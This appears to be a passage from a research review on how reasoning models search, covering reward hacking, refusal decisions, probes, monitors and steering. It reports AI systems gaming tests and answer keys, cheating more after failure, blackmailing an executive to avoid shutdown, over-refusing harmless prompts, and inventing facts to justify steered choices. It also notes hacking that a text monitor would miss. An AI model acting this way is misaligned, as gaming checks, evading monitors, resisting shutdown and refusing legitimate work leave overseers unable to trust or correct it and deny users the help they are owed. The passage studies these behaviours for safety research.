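*Hack-Verifiable Environments* (Roth, Samanta et al., 2026) varied the difficulty of the task instead. It tested five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on Wordle, the Tower of Hanoi and a sliding-tile puzzle. Each model played ten games of each puzzle at each of five difficulty levels. The models could look through files that contained the solution and a bug in the game's code. A program recorded every use of either one, so the results did not depend on a judge. For most models and puzzles, hacking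 became steadily more common as the game became harder. The loopholes were the same at every level, so this is good evidence that models hack more when it is harder to solve the task honestly.

Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) found the opposite pattern in *ImpossibleBench*. They altered the tests in existing programming tasks to contradict the written specification and told models to follow the specification, so any model that passed the tests had cheated. On the tasks taken from SWE-bench, a collection of bugs in real software, models cheated more often when the original task was easy.

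The two results may be compatible. Making the puzzle harder lengthened the honest route but left the loophole unchanged. The impossible tasks had no honest route to a pass at any level, and harder tasks may have made cheating harder because, as Zhong and colleagues suggest, a model might need more time to understand the code. Both results are consistent with hacking depending on how much effort it takes relative to honest work.

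*Coding or Cheating?* (2026) offers weaker support. Across eight models and twenty programming tasks, more models tended to attempt hacks on the tasks with the most variable scores. The paper treats variable scores as a sign that a task is at the limit of what the models can solve, but successful hacks could themselves make the scores more variable.

Gerson and Aditya had models play chess and an enlarged version of noughts and crosses against a strong computer opponent. A win earned 10 points and a loss deducted 1. Models could also trade points for hints about the best move, a legitimate alternative to hacking. As hints required more points, o3, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro took fewer of them and hacked more. At 11 points per hint, a win with one hint scored no more than a loss, and these models almost never took one. The weaker o3-mini and gpt-oss models often still did. The stronger models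 therefore hacked more as the honest route became less rewarding relative to hacking, though the experiment changed the points involved and not the amount of reasoning required.

Some recent hacks take a lot of work. Rogero cites an Anthropic report that Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes worked out which benchmark it was facing, then tried to find the answer key online and decode it. Anthropic documented two successful attempts and sixteen failures. The hack may still have looked easier than the task, a difficult test of web research. But a forced answer would get no reward until the model had the key, so TRACE would give even a successful attempt a low score.

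### Hacking after honest attempts fail

Impossible tasks are a good place to look for last-resort hacking, because an honest model is bound to fail the tests. When Zhong and colleagues allowed several submissions with feedback on failed tests, the average cheating rate on SWE-bench tasks with contradictory tests rose from 33 to 38 per cent. They suggest that models become more inclined to cheat after an honest attempt fails. The increase is modest evidence of last-resort hacking, since extra submissions also give models more chances to cheat. The 33 per cent rate with a single submission does not show that models cheated immediately either, because they could run code and might have seen an honest solution fail before submitting.

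Giving the models a way to stop had a larger effect. The researchers told them to flag the task for a human if they found an error in it, and flagging ended the attempt. On the same contradictory tasks, GPT-5's cheating rate fell from 54 to 9 per cent and o3's from 49 to 12. Claude Opus 4.1's changed much less. This suggests that the two OpenAI models often cheated because they had no other acceptable way to stop, which fits cheating as a last resort better than a preference for shortcuts. However, the instruction also reminded the models that the tests might be wrong, which may explain part of the drop.

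The exact rates are uncertain because *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) leaves out 66 of these 348 contradictory tasks, whose altered test files were broken. The omission should matter less for comparisons that use the same tasks with and without a way out.

Gerson and Aditya tested the effect of failure more directly by having o3 and GPT-5 play a practice game first. Both models hacked more in the official game after losing the practice game than after winning it. Their use of bought hints increased even more, so failure made them more likely to seek either kind of help. Simply telling o3 that it had lost a practice game made little difference. Telling GPT-5 had an effect, but a smaller one than having it play and lose.

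In Roth and colleagues' puzzles, telling models that their existence depended on winning also hardly changed how often they hacked, though Claude and Gemini hacked slightly less. Actual difficulty seems to affect hacking more than being told the stakes are high.

An earlier choice may have already made a hack more likely before the loss that seems to have prompted it. Gerson and Aditya resampled four of o3's runs, generating 20 continuations from before and after each action. In the two runs that ended in hacking, the most influential action was an early attempt to read the opponent's code. The attempt failed and gave o3 no information, yet continuations that included it ended in hacking more often. In the other two runs, o3 went straight to the practice game, which made it more likely to buy a hint. This evidence comes from only four runs, and the researchers found no comparable action for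 GPT-5.

Some of the strongest evidence for the last-resort shape comes from activations. In Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), researchers identified patterns in Claude Sonnet 4.5's activations that correspond to emotion words. They had the model write stories about characters feeling each emotion and recorded its activations as it processed the stories. They then gave the model programming tasks with requirements that no honest solution could meet.

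In one task, the model had to add up a list of numbers within an impossibly short time. Its first solution was correct but too slow. The pattern for "desperate" started low, rose after each failure, and peaked when the model considered a shortcut that worked only for the numbers in the tests. It fell once the shortcut passed. The model found the shortcut by examining the tests after honest attempts had failed, so more searching enabled it to cheat.

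The researchers also artificially strengthened the "desperate" pattern across a set of similar tasks, and the model hacked more. Strengthening the "calm" pattern reduced hacking. The "desperate" pattern can therefore cause hacking, though the experiment doesn't show how much of failure's ordinary effect on hacking occurs through it. In some cases, strengthening the "desperate" pattern increased cheating while the text remained composed and methodical, so a monitor that looked for frantic backtracking would miss those cases.

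Anthropic's *Claude Mythos Preview System Card* reports similar behaviour in a later model. It states that the rare incidents that concerned the company generally involved excessive measures on difficult tasks. *Overview*, a summary of the card, describes "distress-driven reward hacking", in which patterns for negative emotions become active after repeated failure. This supports the last-resort shape.

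According to another summary, *Reward Hacking*, the card reports that Claude Mythos Preview hacked 37.5 per cent of impossible programming problems, or 20 per cent when the prompt discouraged hacking. The figures for the earlier Claude Opus 4.6 were 45 and 37.5 per cent. These rates are less informative about search shape because they don't show whether the models tried honestly first.

A model that fails at one way of cheating can also try another. Rogero describes agents that searched the web for leaked answers, turned to the test's source code when they found none, and looked for workarounds when developers blocked that route. These agents backtrack, but each new branch is another exploit. A trace with many failed branches therefore does not show that a model made an honest effort before it cheated.

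### From last resort to shortcut

The same model can move from one shape to the other. Roth and colleagues had GPT-5-Codex, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro play ten games of Wordle in a row, with a memory of earlier games. They repeated this 20 times for each model. A model often played several games, including wins and losses, before its first hack. After the first hack, it almost always hacked again.

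Once a model has found the solution file, it can go straight to it next time, so the behaviour Roth and colleagues call addictive may be a long search followed by shortcuts. Delay alone does not show that the first hack was a last resort, since the model might have used the file in the opening game if it had found it by then.

Reinforcement learning could produce the same change on a larger scale. If a model finds an exploit after many failed attempts and earns a reward for it, training makes that exploit more likely, and the model may eventually use it without trying anything else. A developer using TRACE might miss the first few hacks, then see scores rise once the model uses the exploit directly.

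There is less evidence on timing within a single trace. In *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations*, Wilhelm, Wittkopp and Kao (2026) trained versions of three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on data that included examples of reward hacking. They trained a classifier to distinguish these versions from ordinary ones by their activations. In reasoning traces of up to 512 tokens, the signal for hacking was strongest early in Llama's traces and late in Qwen's. In Falcon's, it was strongest late when only a few of the training examples involved hacking, and more evenly spread when many did.

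The classifier learned to recognise which training a model had received, not when the model chose to hack. The curves may therefore show only where in a trace the two versions of each model differ most. They do not establish that Llama hacks as an immediate shortcut or that Qwen hacks as a last resort.

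## Search shape and the decision to refuse

A model deciding whether to answer a request can err by complying with a harmful one or refusing a harmless one. The attack success rate is the share of harmful prompts that a model complies with, and the over-refusal rate is the share of harmless prompts it refuses. Researchers need both figures because a model that refuses everything has an attack success rate of zero but is useless.

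Many researchers expect reasoning to make models less likely both to comply with harmful requests and to refuse harmless ones. Someone who asks which cleaning products are dangerous to mix may want to prevent an accident or to cause one. A model that reasons before replying can weigh both interpretations instead of acting on its first impression. Deliberative alignment builds on this idea by training models to reason about written safety policies before they answer. *Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety* (2025) describes a related method that uses reinforcement learning on harmful, harmless and ambiguous prompts, with a reward that discourages overcautious refusals. But learning to reason about safety may not be enough. Pathmanathan and Huang (2026), in *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains*, found that models can retain unsafe behaviour they had before deliberative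 alignment training.

### A prediction from the first token

In *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026) tested the expectation on four open-weight models: Qwen3-8B, Olmo-3-7B-Think, Phi-4-Reasoning and gpt-oss-20b. They used 2,500 harmful and 2,885 harmless prompts from difficult collections, because the safer models already refuse nearly all the harmful prompts in several standard ones. Four classifiers judged whether each final response was a refusal.

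The researchers trained a linear probe on each model's activations at the first token of the trace, before the model had written any visible reasoning. The probe predicted whether the model would refuse with an AUROC of 0.84 to 0.95, compared with 0.50 for random guessing. Predictions from the first token's text were mostly no better than chance. *First Token Matters* (2026) attributes this to models favouring openings such as "Okay" whether or not they go on to refuse.

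This is strong evidence that the prompt largely determines the outcome, but it doesn't show that the model has already decided. Activations at the first token depend only on the prompt and that token. If a model always opens with "Okay", the probe makes the same prediction for every trace from a given prompt. It can learn which prompts the model tends to refuse, but it can't predict which traces from the same prompt will end in a refusal. Ri and colleagues also did not compare the probe with a classifier given the prompt's text, so some of the signal may reflect the topic.

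A model can also recognise harm before it decides to refuse. In a small medical test, *What the model knows but does not say* (2026) examined a model's internal state while it read unsafe requests. Signs of concern appeared for 11 of the 14 requests that the model later refused, but explicit signs of refusal appeared for only 5. Signs of the same concerns also appeared for six requests that the model answered. A probe that detects concern could therefore predict many refusals before the model decides to refuse.

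Refusal seems more predictable from the prompt than sycophancy. Duszenko's probes detected sycophancy from the prompt with a balanced accuracy of only 55 to 68 per cent, while Ri and colleagues' probes for refusal reached 76 to 88 per cent, though on different models.

### Continuation variance

To find out how much the rest of the trace matters, Ri and colleagues generated eight traces for each prompt and cut each one at every fifth of its length. They then had the model write eight final responses from each cut. If *q* is the share of those responses that are refusals,

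continuation variance = 4*q*(1 − *q*).

For *q* = 0.5, this is 4 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 1, the maximum. For *q* = 0.95, it is 4 × 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.19. With only eight responses, a model that decided by tossing a fair coin would average 0.875 rather than 1, because eight tosses often split unevenly.

The average was below 0.2 in all four models after the first fifth of the trace, and it fell further with each later cut. Ri and colleagues conclude that the model mostly follows the course set by its opening, and that the outcome rarely changes after the first fifth. However, the average could be this low even if a minority of cases were undecided. If 80% of cuts were completely settled and the other 20% were coin tosses, the average would be 0.175.

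The measure also compares only responses from the same cut. A model that refused all eight times after a fifth of its trace and complied all eight times at the end would score zero at both points, even though it reversed its decision. Low variance therefore shows that the model has a clear preference at each point, but not that the preference stays the same.

In another test, the researchers generated 32 responses to each prompt with reasoning and 32 without it, and recorded whether most of each set were refusals. The majority was the same for between 70 and 97 per cent of prompts, depending on the model and the type of prompt. Where reasoning changed the majority, no model improved on both harmful and harmless prompts. Three of the models tended to comply more with both, and gpt-oss-20b refused more of both. Forcing the models to reason past their natural stopping point changed little. In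 *Refuse without Refusal* (2026), the cue "Let's think step by step" made only small and inconsistent differences to how often four families of models refused harmless requests.

### Changes of stance

A trace about cleaning products might first warn that the fumes could hurt someone and then suggest that the user probably wants to avoid an accident. Ri and colleagues use the term "oscillation" for a switch like this between leaning towards refusal and leaning towards compliance. To find oscillations, they had three language models label every sentence in four traces for each of 500 prompts. To measure an oscillation's effect, they cut the trace just before and just after it and generated 100 final responses from each cut.

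Only 15 to 34 per cent of traces contained a change of stance, depending on the model. Between 71 and 92 per cent of those changes had no statistically significant effect on the final response.

| Model | Changes of stance per trace | Changes with a significant effect per trace |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 1.20 | 0.10 |
| Olmo-3-7B-Think | 1.43 | 0.19 |
| Phi-4-Reasoning | 0.66 | 0.14 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 0.32 | 0.09 |

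About three-quarters of the changes came when at least 95 per cent of the responses were already the same, so most of this apparent deliberation seems performative, like much of DeepSeek-R1's reasoning on easy factual questions. But when a change had a significant effect, it moved the responses in the direction the text suggested 87 to 98 per cent of the time, so the text can be a good guide when the outcome is still open.

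Labelling errors may make the share of ineffective changes look larger than it is. All three labelling models agreed on 64 per cent of sentences, and a mislabelled sentence can be counted as a change of stance when none occurred, which would have no effect on the response. A real change can also appear to have no effect if the refusal rate is already at its limit. For example, if the model already refuses every time, a sentence that turns towards refusal can't raise the rate.

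### Defences meant to induce deliberation

Ri and colleagues then tested nine defences. Three insert safety reminders or checks while the model reasons, and six train it to reason about safety. The table gives some of the larger effects, in percentages. The last column, calculated from the other two, is the refusal rate on harmful prompts minus the refusal rate on harmless ones. A model that refused every harmful prompt and no harmless ones would score 100.

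| Model and defence | Complied with harmful prompts | Refused harmless prompts | Gap in refusal rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, none | 86.9 | 6.0 | 7.1 |
| Qwen3-8B, ThinkSafe (training) | 30.9 | 44.6 | 24.5 |
| Olmo-3-7B-Think, none | 70.6 | 21.2 | 8.2 |
| Olmo-3-7B-Think, SafeRemind (reminders) | 32.5 | 44.9 | 22.6 |
| Phi-4-Reasoning, none | 47.3 | 38.5 | 14.2 |
| Phi-4-Reasoning, SafePath (reminder) | 31.9 | 71.9 | −3.8 |
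| gpt-oss-20b, none | 26.5 | 44.9 | 28.6 |
| gpt-oss-20b, STAR-1 (training) | 71.7 | 14.8 | 13.5 |

None of the 36 combinations of model and defence reduced both compliance with harmful prompts and refusal of harmless ones. Ri and colleagues conclude that the defences mostly trade one kind of error for the other. The trade is not always even. ThinkSafe cut Qwen3-8B's compliance with harmful prompts by 56 points and raised its refusals of harmless ones by 39. Greater strictness alone would account for some of that net gain, since a model that refuses almost nothing must refuse harmful and harmless prompts at similar rates. With the SafePath reminder, by contrast, Phi-4-Reasoning refused harmless prompts more often than harmful ones.

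Measured over-refusal also depends on the test. *ThinkSafe* (2026), which introduced that defence, reports a favourable balance between safety and reasoning ability, but it measures over-refusal on XSTest, which is easier than OR-Bench. In Ri and colleagues' tests, the four undefended models refused only 1 to 11 per cent of XSTest prompts, compared with 6 to 58 per cent of OR-Bench prompts.

The reminders also reduced changes of stance, including the effective ones, in 22 of 24 comparisons. Training on a model's own traces had a similar effect, while training on traces from elsewhere reduced the total but largely preserved the effective changes. The defences therefore did not make the models deliberate more. A reminder can still work by directing the reasoning well from the start. *Safety Recovery in Reasoning Models Is Only a Few Early Steering Steps* reports that a brief reminder to think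 safely is needed only in the first few steps. If the rest of the trace tends to follow its opening, a reminder should have the most effect there.

### Prompts on which the trace matters

Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025), in *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, compared different traces for the same prompt, which the first-token probe cannot do. Their four models included Qwen3-8B and gpt-oss-20b. For each of 1,946 harmful or borderline prompts, a model wrote five traces and then five responses from each trace. A separate evaluator scored every response from 0 (refusal) to 1 (full compliance).

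Yamaguchi and colleagues conclude that the trace influences whether the model refuses. In all four models, the average standard deviation of the response scores fell substantially once the trace was fixed, and for gpt-oss-20b it fell to 0.003. In the extreme case, where every response from one trace scores 0 and every response from another scores 1, the standard deviation is 0.5 across all the responses but zero within each trace, so the choice of trace accounts for all the variation.

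They then resampled traces sentence by sentence on 32 prompts where the outcome depended heavily on the trace. In DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, the outcome was often settled after the first sentence, and openings with almost the same meaning could lead to opposite outcomes. In gpt-oss-20b, the outcome settled more gradually.

These results are compatible with Ri and colleagues' averages. Most prompts lead to the same outcome whichever trace the model writes, but for a minority the outcome depends on the trace, and Yamaguchi and colleagues deliberately chose prompts from that minority. Ri and colleagues cut the trace no earlier than a fifth of the way through, so low variance at that point could mean that the model decided while processing the prompt or while writing the opening sentences of the trace.

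### When an instant decision is enough

A plainly harmful request needs no long deliberation, and Ri and colleagues acknowledge that early predictability is not a failure in itself. The same caution applies to *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (Kim and Kumar, 2026), which describes much safety reasoning as a "rubber stamp" for a predetermined response. Kim and Kumar gave four open-weight models 1,000 harmful prompts. The reasoning mostly stayed safe, but when it became harmful, the answer tended to be harmful too. This failure to recover is a weakness, but the prompts were unambiguous, as Kim and Kumar note, so reasoning that stayed safe and led straight to a refusal may have been appropriate.

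Ri and colleagues' main models had only 7 to 20 billion parameters, and larger ones might deliberate better. *When does chain-of-thought improve safety?* (2026) tested 18 models, including much larger and proprietary ones, using the same gap in refusal rates as in the table above. Of five reasoning models, only DeepSeek-R1 clearly beat its non-reasoning counterpart, with a gap of 71 points against DeepSeek-V3's 54. OpenAI's o4-mini scored 47 against GPT-4.1 Mini's 83, mainly because o4-mini refused about half of the harmless prompts. The closest comparison was between two 235-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3 with the same base model. The reasoning version scored 43 and the other 65, so size alone does not ensure that reasoning improves refusal decisions.

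The same paper sorted 2,844 traces by how they treated the decision. Traces that weighed reasons on both sides led to the right decision on 81 per cent of harmful prompts and 81 per cent of harmless ones. Traces that assessed the request but treated the decision as straightforward did so on 61 per cent of harmful prompts and 97 per cent of harmless ones. Weighing both sides was therefore associated with fewer errors on harmful prompts and more on harmless ones, while the average of the two rates was almost the same, at 81 and 79 per cent. The reasoning version of Qwen3 weighed both sides in 85 per cent of its traces, compared with 68 per cent for DeepSeek-R1, but was much worse at telling harmful prompts from harmless ones.

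### Predicting unsafe answers from partial traces

Later reasoning may make the outcome easier to predict, even if it rarely changes it. *Can We Predict Alignment Before Models Finish Thinking?* (Chan, Yong and Bach, 2025) studied models that had learned to reason from mathematics and science examples without further safety training. Their traces often contained both an acknowledgement that a request was illegal and a plan for answering it, which made the text hard to interpret. On 60 test traces, a linear probe trained on activations from 100 examples predicted the outcome better than GPT-4.1 and a group of seven graduate students. The students who had studied labelled examples did worse than those who had not.

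The probe's advantage depended on the model. For s1.1-7B, the probe identified safe responses with an F1 of 69 on one benchmark, compared with 52 for a monitor based on GPT-4.1 nano. For two models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, its F1 was 56 to 58. A text classifier matched or beat the probe on those two models, on a measure that does not depend on a single threshold.

Chan and colleagues then applied the probe to partial traces. Its F1 rose steadily from about 50 before any reasoning to between 75 and 80 at the end, and they estimate that a monitor needs about half the trace for a reliable prediction. A developer could therefore stop some harmful responses early, but would make more mistakes the earlier it intervened.

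*Monitoring the Internal Monologue* (Chrabąszcz, Szymczyk and colleagues, 2026) tracks the probe's reading through the whole trace and calls this series of readings a probe trajectory. Readings from single tokens were too erratic, changing by an average of 0.26 on a scale from 0 to 1 between neighbouring tokens, so the researchers combined the strongest activations up to each point. This raised the average AUROC for predicting harmful responses from 0.72 to 0.93 across seven models with 4 to 32 billion parameters.

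Predictions of harmful responses improved gradually as the trace went on, and depended most on where the trajectory settled. Predictions of mathematical errors were nearly as good after 5 per cent of the trace as at the end, and depended more on how much the trajectory fluctuated. A monitor tuned to detect unstable reasoning in mathematics might therefore miss a harmful answer that the model approaches steadily.

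The probe may improve gradually even if the model decides early to comply, because the model may then draft its response in the trace, which gives the probe more to detect. Forcing the model to answer at the same points would help show whether it decides early or gradually. The trajectory method also misses many of the hardest cases. It caught only about 40 per cent of harmful responses that followed harmless-looking traces, at a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent.

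Some models may turn towards compliance just before they answer. Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Falls off a Cliff*, used a probe to estimate the chance of refusal at each token. In several models with weak safety training, the estimate rose, levelled off and then dropped sharply in the last few tokens before the answer. Phi-4-Reasoning and the reasoning version of Qwen3 showed little or no drop. Yin and colleagues interpret the drop to mean that the models intended to refuse but that this intention was suppressed.

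However, the probe may have learned to recognise harmful topics rather than refusal, because its training examples contrasted refusals of harmful requests with ordinary answers to harmless ones. It also learned only from final tokens, so its readings at earlier tokens are less reliable. Stronger evidence is that disabling about 3 per cent of the attention heads, the components that carry information between tokens, brought attack success rates below 10 per cent. Cutting the reasoning short also made the models refuse more often, so the later reasoning in these models made compliance more likely.

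## Whether search shape is a cause or a symptom

A developer who trains a model to compare alternatives in the hope of making it less sycophantic assumes that the shape of the search affects sycophancy. The argument for that assumption has four premises.

1. The shape of the search varies when the prompt stays the same. To show this, researchers need many traces per prompt, some that end in the failure and some that don't.
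2. The text of the trace affects the outcome. Researchers have to change the text and see whether the answer or action changes.
3. Changing the shape alone changes how often the failure occurs. This requires traces that present the same material, at the same length, in a different arrangement.
4. The effect holds across models and tasks. Researchers have to repeat the intervention on several model families and several kinds of question.

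The second premise can be true even if the third is false. If a trace contains the words "the whole journey takes three hours", the model is more likely to answer 40 km/h to the train question, and this may hold regardless of how many branches surround those words. The text would then affect the answer through its content rather than its shape.

### Rival explanations

A hard question, or an early misreading of an easier one, may cause both backtracking and errors. d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models*, analysed more than a million traces and found that changes of strategy partway through were rare and seldom improved accuracy. They call these changes symptoms of unstable reasoning. Yet when they artificially triggered a change at moments of high uncertainty, accuracy reliably improved. Changing strategy can therefore help even if it correlates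 with errors, just as painkillers help even though people who take them have more headaches than people who don't.

Alternatively, the model may lean towards an answer before the trace begins and then write text to fit it. A strong leaning would produce a straight trace and a weak leaning a hesitant one, so the prompt would cause both the trace's shape and the failure.

The labels may also be misleading. Cheng, Sodagar and colleagues (2026), in *On the Interplay between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models*, counted the sentences in which a model proposes an answer and could plausibly stop. They tested Olmo 3 32B, Qwen3-32B and R1-Distill-Qwen-32B on five benchmarks. In 84 to 89 per cent of traces, the model proposed only one distinct answer, typically five to nine times. A word such as "Wait" or "But" followed at least half of the proposals before the last one.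 A method that treats these words as backtracking would therefore include many re-checks of an answer that never changes.

*Can Aha Moments Be Fake?* (2025) estimates how much each step contributes to the answer and concludes that many steps only look like reasoning. Random labelling errors usually weaken a correlation, but errors related to the outcome can create one. For example, a judge told that an answer is wrong may be more likely to label a harmless check as a failed attempt.

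### Steering a decision before the trace begins

If an early decision produces the search shape, changing that decision should change the trace. Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues tested this in *Therefore I am. I Think* (2026), using the choice between calling a tool, such as a weather service, and replying without one. Probes on Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B predicted the choice with an AUROC above 0.90 just before the first word of the trace.

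The researchers then steered the models, which means adding a fixed pattern to their activations. They calculated the pattern from the activations *h* before the trace,

*v* = mean(*h* when the model calls a tool) − mean(*h* when it does not),

and added or subtracted a multiple of *v* while the model processed the prompt and wrote its response. The table gives the percentage of choices that changed at the greatest strength, with 100 test cases per figure.

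| Model and benchmark | Tool call prevented | Tool call induced |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, When2Call | 49 | 62 |
| Qwen3-4B, BFCL | 26 | 53 |
| GLM-Z1-9B, When2Call | 11 | 21 |
| GLM-Z1-9B, BFCL | 58 | 79 |

The paper's abstract gives the range as 7 to 79 per cent, but the lowest figure at full strength is 11 per cent. Steering with a pattern from an unrelated true-or-false task changed none of the choices.

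The steered model often justified its new choice in the trace. In one case, a user asks for the song "Baby Shark", but the only available tool sets the volume. Without steering, Qwen3-4B explains that it can't play music. With steering, it notes the same mismatch but decides that the user may have meant the volume tool, and sets the volume to 100. Two judge models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, agreed on how to classify 58 of the tool calls that steering induced in Qwen3-4B on When2Call. In 53 of these, they judged that Qwen3-4B had invented facts or intentions to support the call.

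Steering also changed the length of the reasoning. When it induced a tool call in this setting, the average trace grew from 420 to 735 tokens. In 55 cases, Qwen3-4B still called the tool despite steering against it, but the trace more than doubled, from 208 to 477 tokens, and the judges often noted more hedging and re-evaluation.

This is good evidence that an early leaning can produce both the decision and the style of the trace. It doesn't rule out an influence from the trace itself, because the steering continued throughout the response and could have acted on the final choice directly. On When2Call, the same steering induced tool calls in 62 per cent of cases with reasoning on and 29 per cent with it off. The trace may have amplified the steering's effect, or it may only have given the steering more tokens to act on.

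*Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* describes a similar effect in Gemma-2 9B, an ordinary instruction-tuned model. When steered towards a wrong answer, the model sometimes invented false facts to support it.

### Steering backtracking itself

Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors*, steered how models search rather than what they decide. In 500 traces, GPT-4o labelled the passages where a model abandoned one approach for another. The researchers derived a steering pattern from the activations at those passages. They tested it on 50 new tasks in three models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. Adding the pattern increased backtracking, and subtracting it reduced backtracking.

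*Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models* (2025) reports that a pattern taken from a base model not yet trained to reason can also cause backtracking in the reasoning model built from it. The pattern does not work simply by making words such as "wait" more likely. These experiments show that developers can change the shape of a search from inside the model. Venhoff and colleagues measured how often each behaviour occurred, but not whether answers became more accurate or safer.

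Cheng and colleagues come closer to separating cause from symptom. They asked the models to rate their confidence from 0 to 9 after each proposed answer, and derived a steering pattern from the difference between high and low ratings. Steering towards high confidence from partway through the trace made the models propose answers about four fewer times and write about 1,300 fewer tokens. Steering towards low confidence added nearly five proposals and about 2,500 tokens. Accuracy changed little in either case.

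Backtracking therefore seems to be partly a symptom of low confidence. The small effect of steering on accuracy is weak evidence that backtracking is unimportant, because most traces contained only one answer and much of the text that steering added or removed was probably re-checking. Backtracking could still matter in the minority of traces where the model changes its answer.

*On Reasoning Correctness Directions* (Nwadike, Zuhri and colleagues, 2026) introduces *ChainSearch*, a task in which backtracking is explicit. The model must combine some of six given numbers to reach a target, and it writes "BACK" whenever it abandons a branch. To make 425 from 3, 6, 10, 10, 50 and 75, one trace tries 6 × 75 = 450, goes back, and finds 10 × 50 − 75. The researchers trained a 3-million-parameter model from scratch on such traces. Its small size let them test steering at many more places in the network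 than would be practical in a large model.

Near the end of a trace, probes predicted whether the final answer would be right with an AUROC of about 0.94. Steering towards "correct" changed the length of the traces and how often the model backtracked, but it did not consistently improve accuracy. In the main tests on the model's attention heads, no setting corrected more than 5 of 256 answers, and the settings that corrected 5 made 3 or 4 others wrong. One reason may be that knowing a branch is failing does not show which numbers to combine instead.

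The researchers also labelled each intermediate state by whether it could still reach the target. Their published example of a dead end is wrong. After 6 × 75 = 450, the target of 425 can still be reached with the remaining numbers 3, 10, 10 and 50, because 50 ÷ (3 − 10 ÷ 10) = 25 and 450 − 25 = 425. If the labels contain similar mistakes, the results for intermediate states are less certain, but those for final answers are unaffected.

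### Sentences that change the outcome

Steering acts on activations, so it gives only indirect evidence about the text. Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, measured the effect of individual sentences by resampling. They chose ten hard mathematics problems that R1-Distill-Qwen-14B solved between 25 and 75 per cent of the time, and took one right and one wrong trace for each. For every sentence *S*, they generated 100 continuations that kept it and 100 that began with a replacement *T*. The importance of *S* is

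importance(*S*) = *D*[*p*(answers after *T*, where *T* differs in meaning from *S*) ‖ *p*(answers after *S*)],

where *D* is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they diverge. The condition on meaning is necessary because a model often replaces a sentence with a paraphrase, and comparing a sentence with its paraphrase would make even a decisive one look unimportant.

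Sentences that set out a plan or expressed doubt, including backtracking, mattered more than sentences that recalled facts or did calculations. In one problem, the model has to find how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. It multiplies five digits by four and gets 20, which is wrong because the first 6 is 110 in binary and needs only three digits. The chance of a right answer falls until the thirteenth sentence, where the model switches to converting the number to decimal, and then rises sharply. Forced answering misses this turning point, after which the model eventually reaches the right answer, 19.

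A change of direction can therefore affect the answer. But the thirteenth sentence also introduces a better method, and switching to a worse method would have given the search the same shape. The main results come from 20 traces by a single model, and Bogdan and colleagues call the work preliminary.

In *Thought Branches*, Macar and colleagues applied resampling to decisions. In one scenario, a model working as an email assistant learns that an executive plans to shut it down and that it could blackmail him. In tests of four reasoning models, including DeepSeek-R1, sentences about self-preservation had almost no effect on whether the models blackmailed him, while sentences that set out a plan had more. The researchers also measured an idea's resilience, the number of times they had to resample before it stayed out of the rest of the trace. If an idea is deleted only once, it can return a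 few sentences later and make the deletion seem to have no effect.

They then inserted sentences that expressed doubt, raised other options, mentioned consequences or called for a pause. Handwritten sentences and sentences from other traces had effects close to zero on average. Sentences selected from the model's own resampled continuations had larger effects and sometimes eliminated blackmail. This is one of the closest existing tests of the third premise, since some of these sentences make the model reconsider or look at alternatives. But the sentences also add new content, such as the harm that blackmail would do.

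A post on the forum LessWrong, *steering models by editing their chain of thought*, reports the opposite ranking, with inserted text working better than resampling in five safety-related settings, including reward hacking and blackmail. A difference in method may explain this. Macar and colleagues selected resampled sentences with a particular meaning, whereas the post's method only resampled until certain phrases disappeared, which often left the same plan in different words. The inserted text also contained more or less direct instructions, so its success shows that the content of a trace can change behaviour but provides little evidence about search shape.

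### What an edit changes

Deleting or rewriting part of a trace changes its length, content and naturalness at once. The backtracking trace about the train begins "The average of 30 and 60 is 45. Wait, the train spends longer at the lower speed." Deleting the first sentence removes the failed branch, but it also shortens the trace, removes the number 45, and leaves a "Wait" with nothing before it. If the model then answers 40 more often, any of these changes could be the cause. Feng and colleagues' deletion of failed branches has the same problem.

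Replacing the branch with a summary restores some of its content but leaves the trace shorter. Neutral filler text can restore the length, though it makes the trace less natural. *Probing the Trajectories of Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models* (2026) proposes feeding partial traces back to the same model or a different one, partly to test whether the traces contain relevant information beyond their length and style.

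Models may also react to text that isn't theirs. Napa, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?*, found that models were only slightly able to detect edits to their reasoning, and no better with their own traces than with those of other models. *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) tested 14 models on replaced replies in a conversation, not on reasoning traces. Claude Opus 4.6 was the best at telling original replies from replacements, with an AUROC of 0.80, but models that were only asked to continue the conversation almost never mentioned the change. Models openly detecting edits is therefore probably not the main problem with edited traces. The weak effect of Macar and colleagues' handwritten sentences suggests that a model can still ignore a sentence that doesn't fit, even without recognising that someone inserted it.

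Steering avoids these problems, but if a pattern changes both backtracking and confidence, a later change in overconfidence could come from either.

### An experiment that would isolate shape

A better test would keep the sentences and change their arrangement. Researchers could start with 200 questions on which a model adopts a user's wrong suggestion in 30 to 70 per cent of attempts, so that the rate can move in either direction. They would take two short arguments from the model's own traces, one for the suggested answer and one for the right answer, and arrange them in two ways.

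- In the back-and-forth version, the trace gives the whole argument for one answer, sets it aside and turns to the other.
- In the side-by-side version, the trace names both answers at the start and alternates between the two arguments.

Both versions would be the same length and stop before a conclusion. Each would come in two orders, so that neither answer always comes last. The model would write the linking phrases, and the researchers would discard any version the model would be very unlikely to write. They would then generate 100 continuations of each version with the user's suggestion in the prompt and 100 without it.

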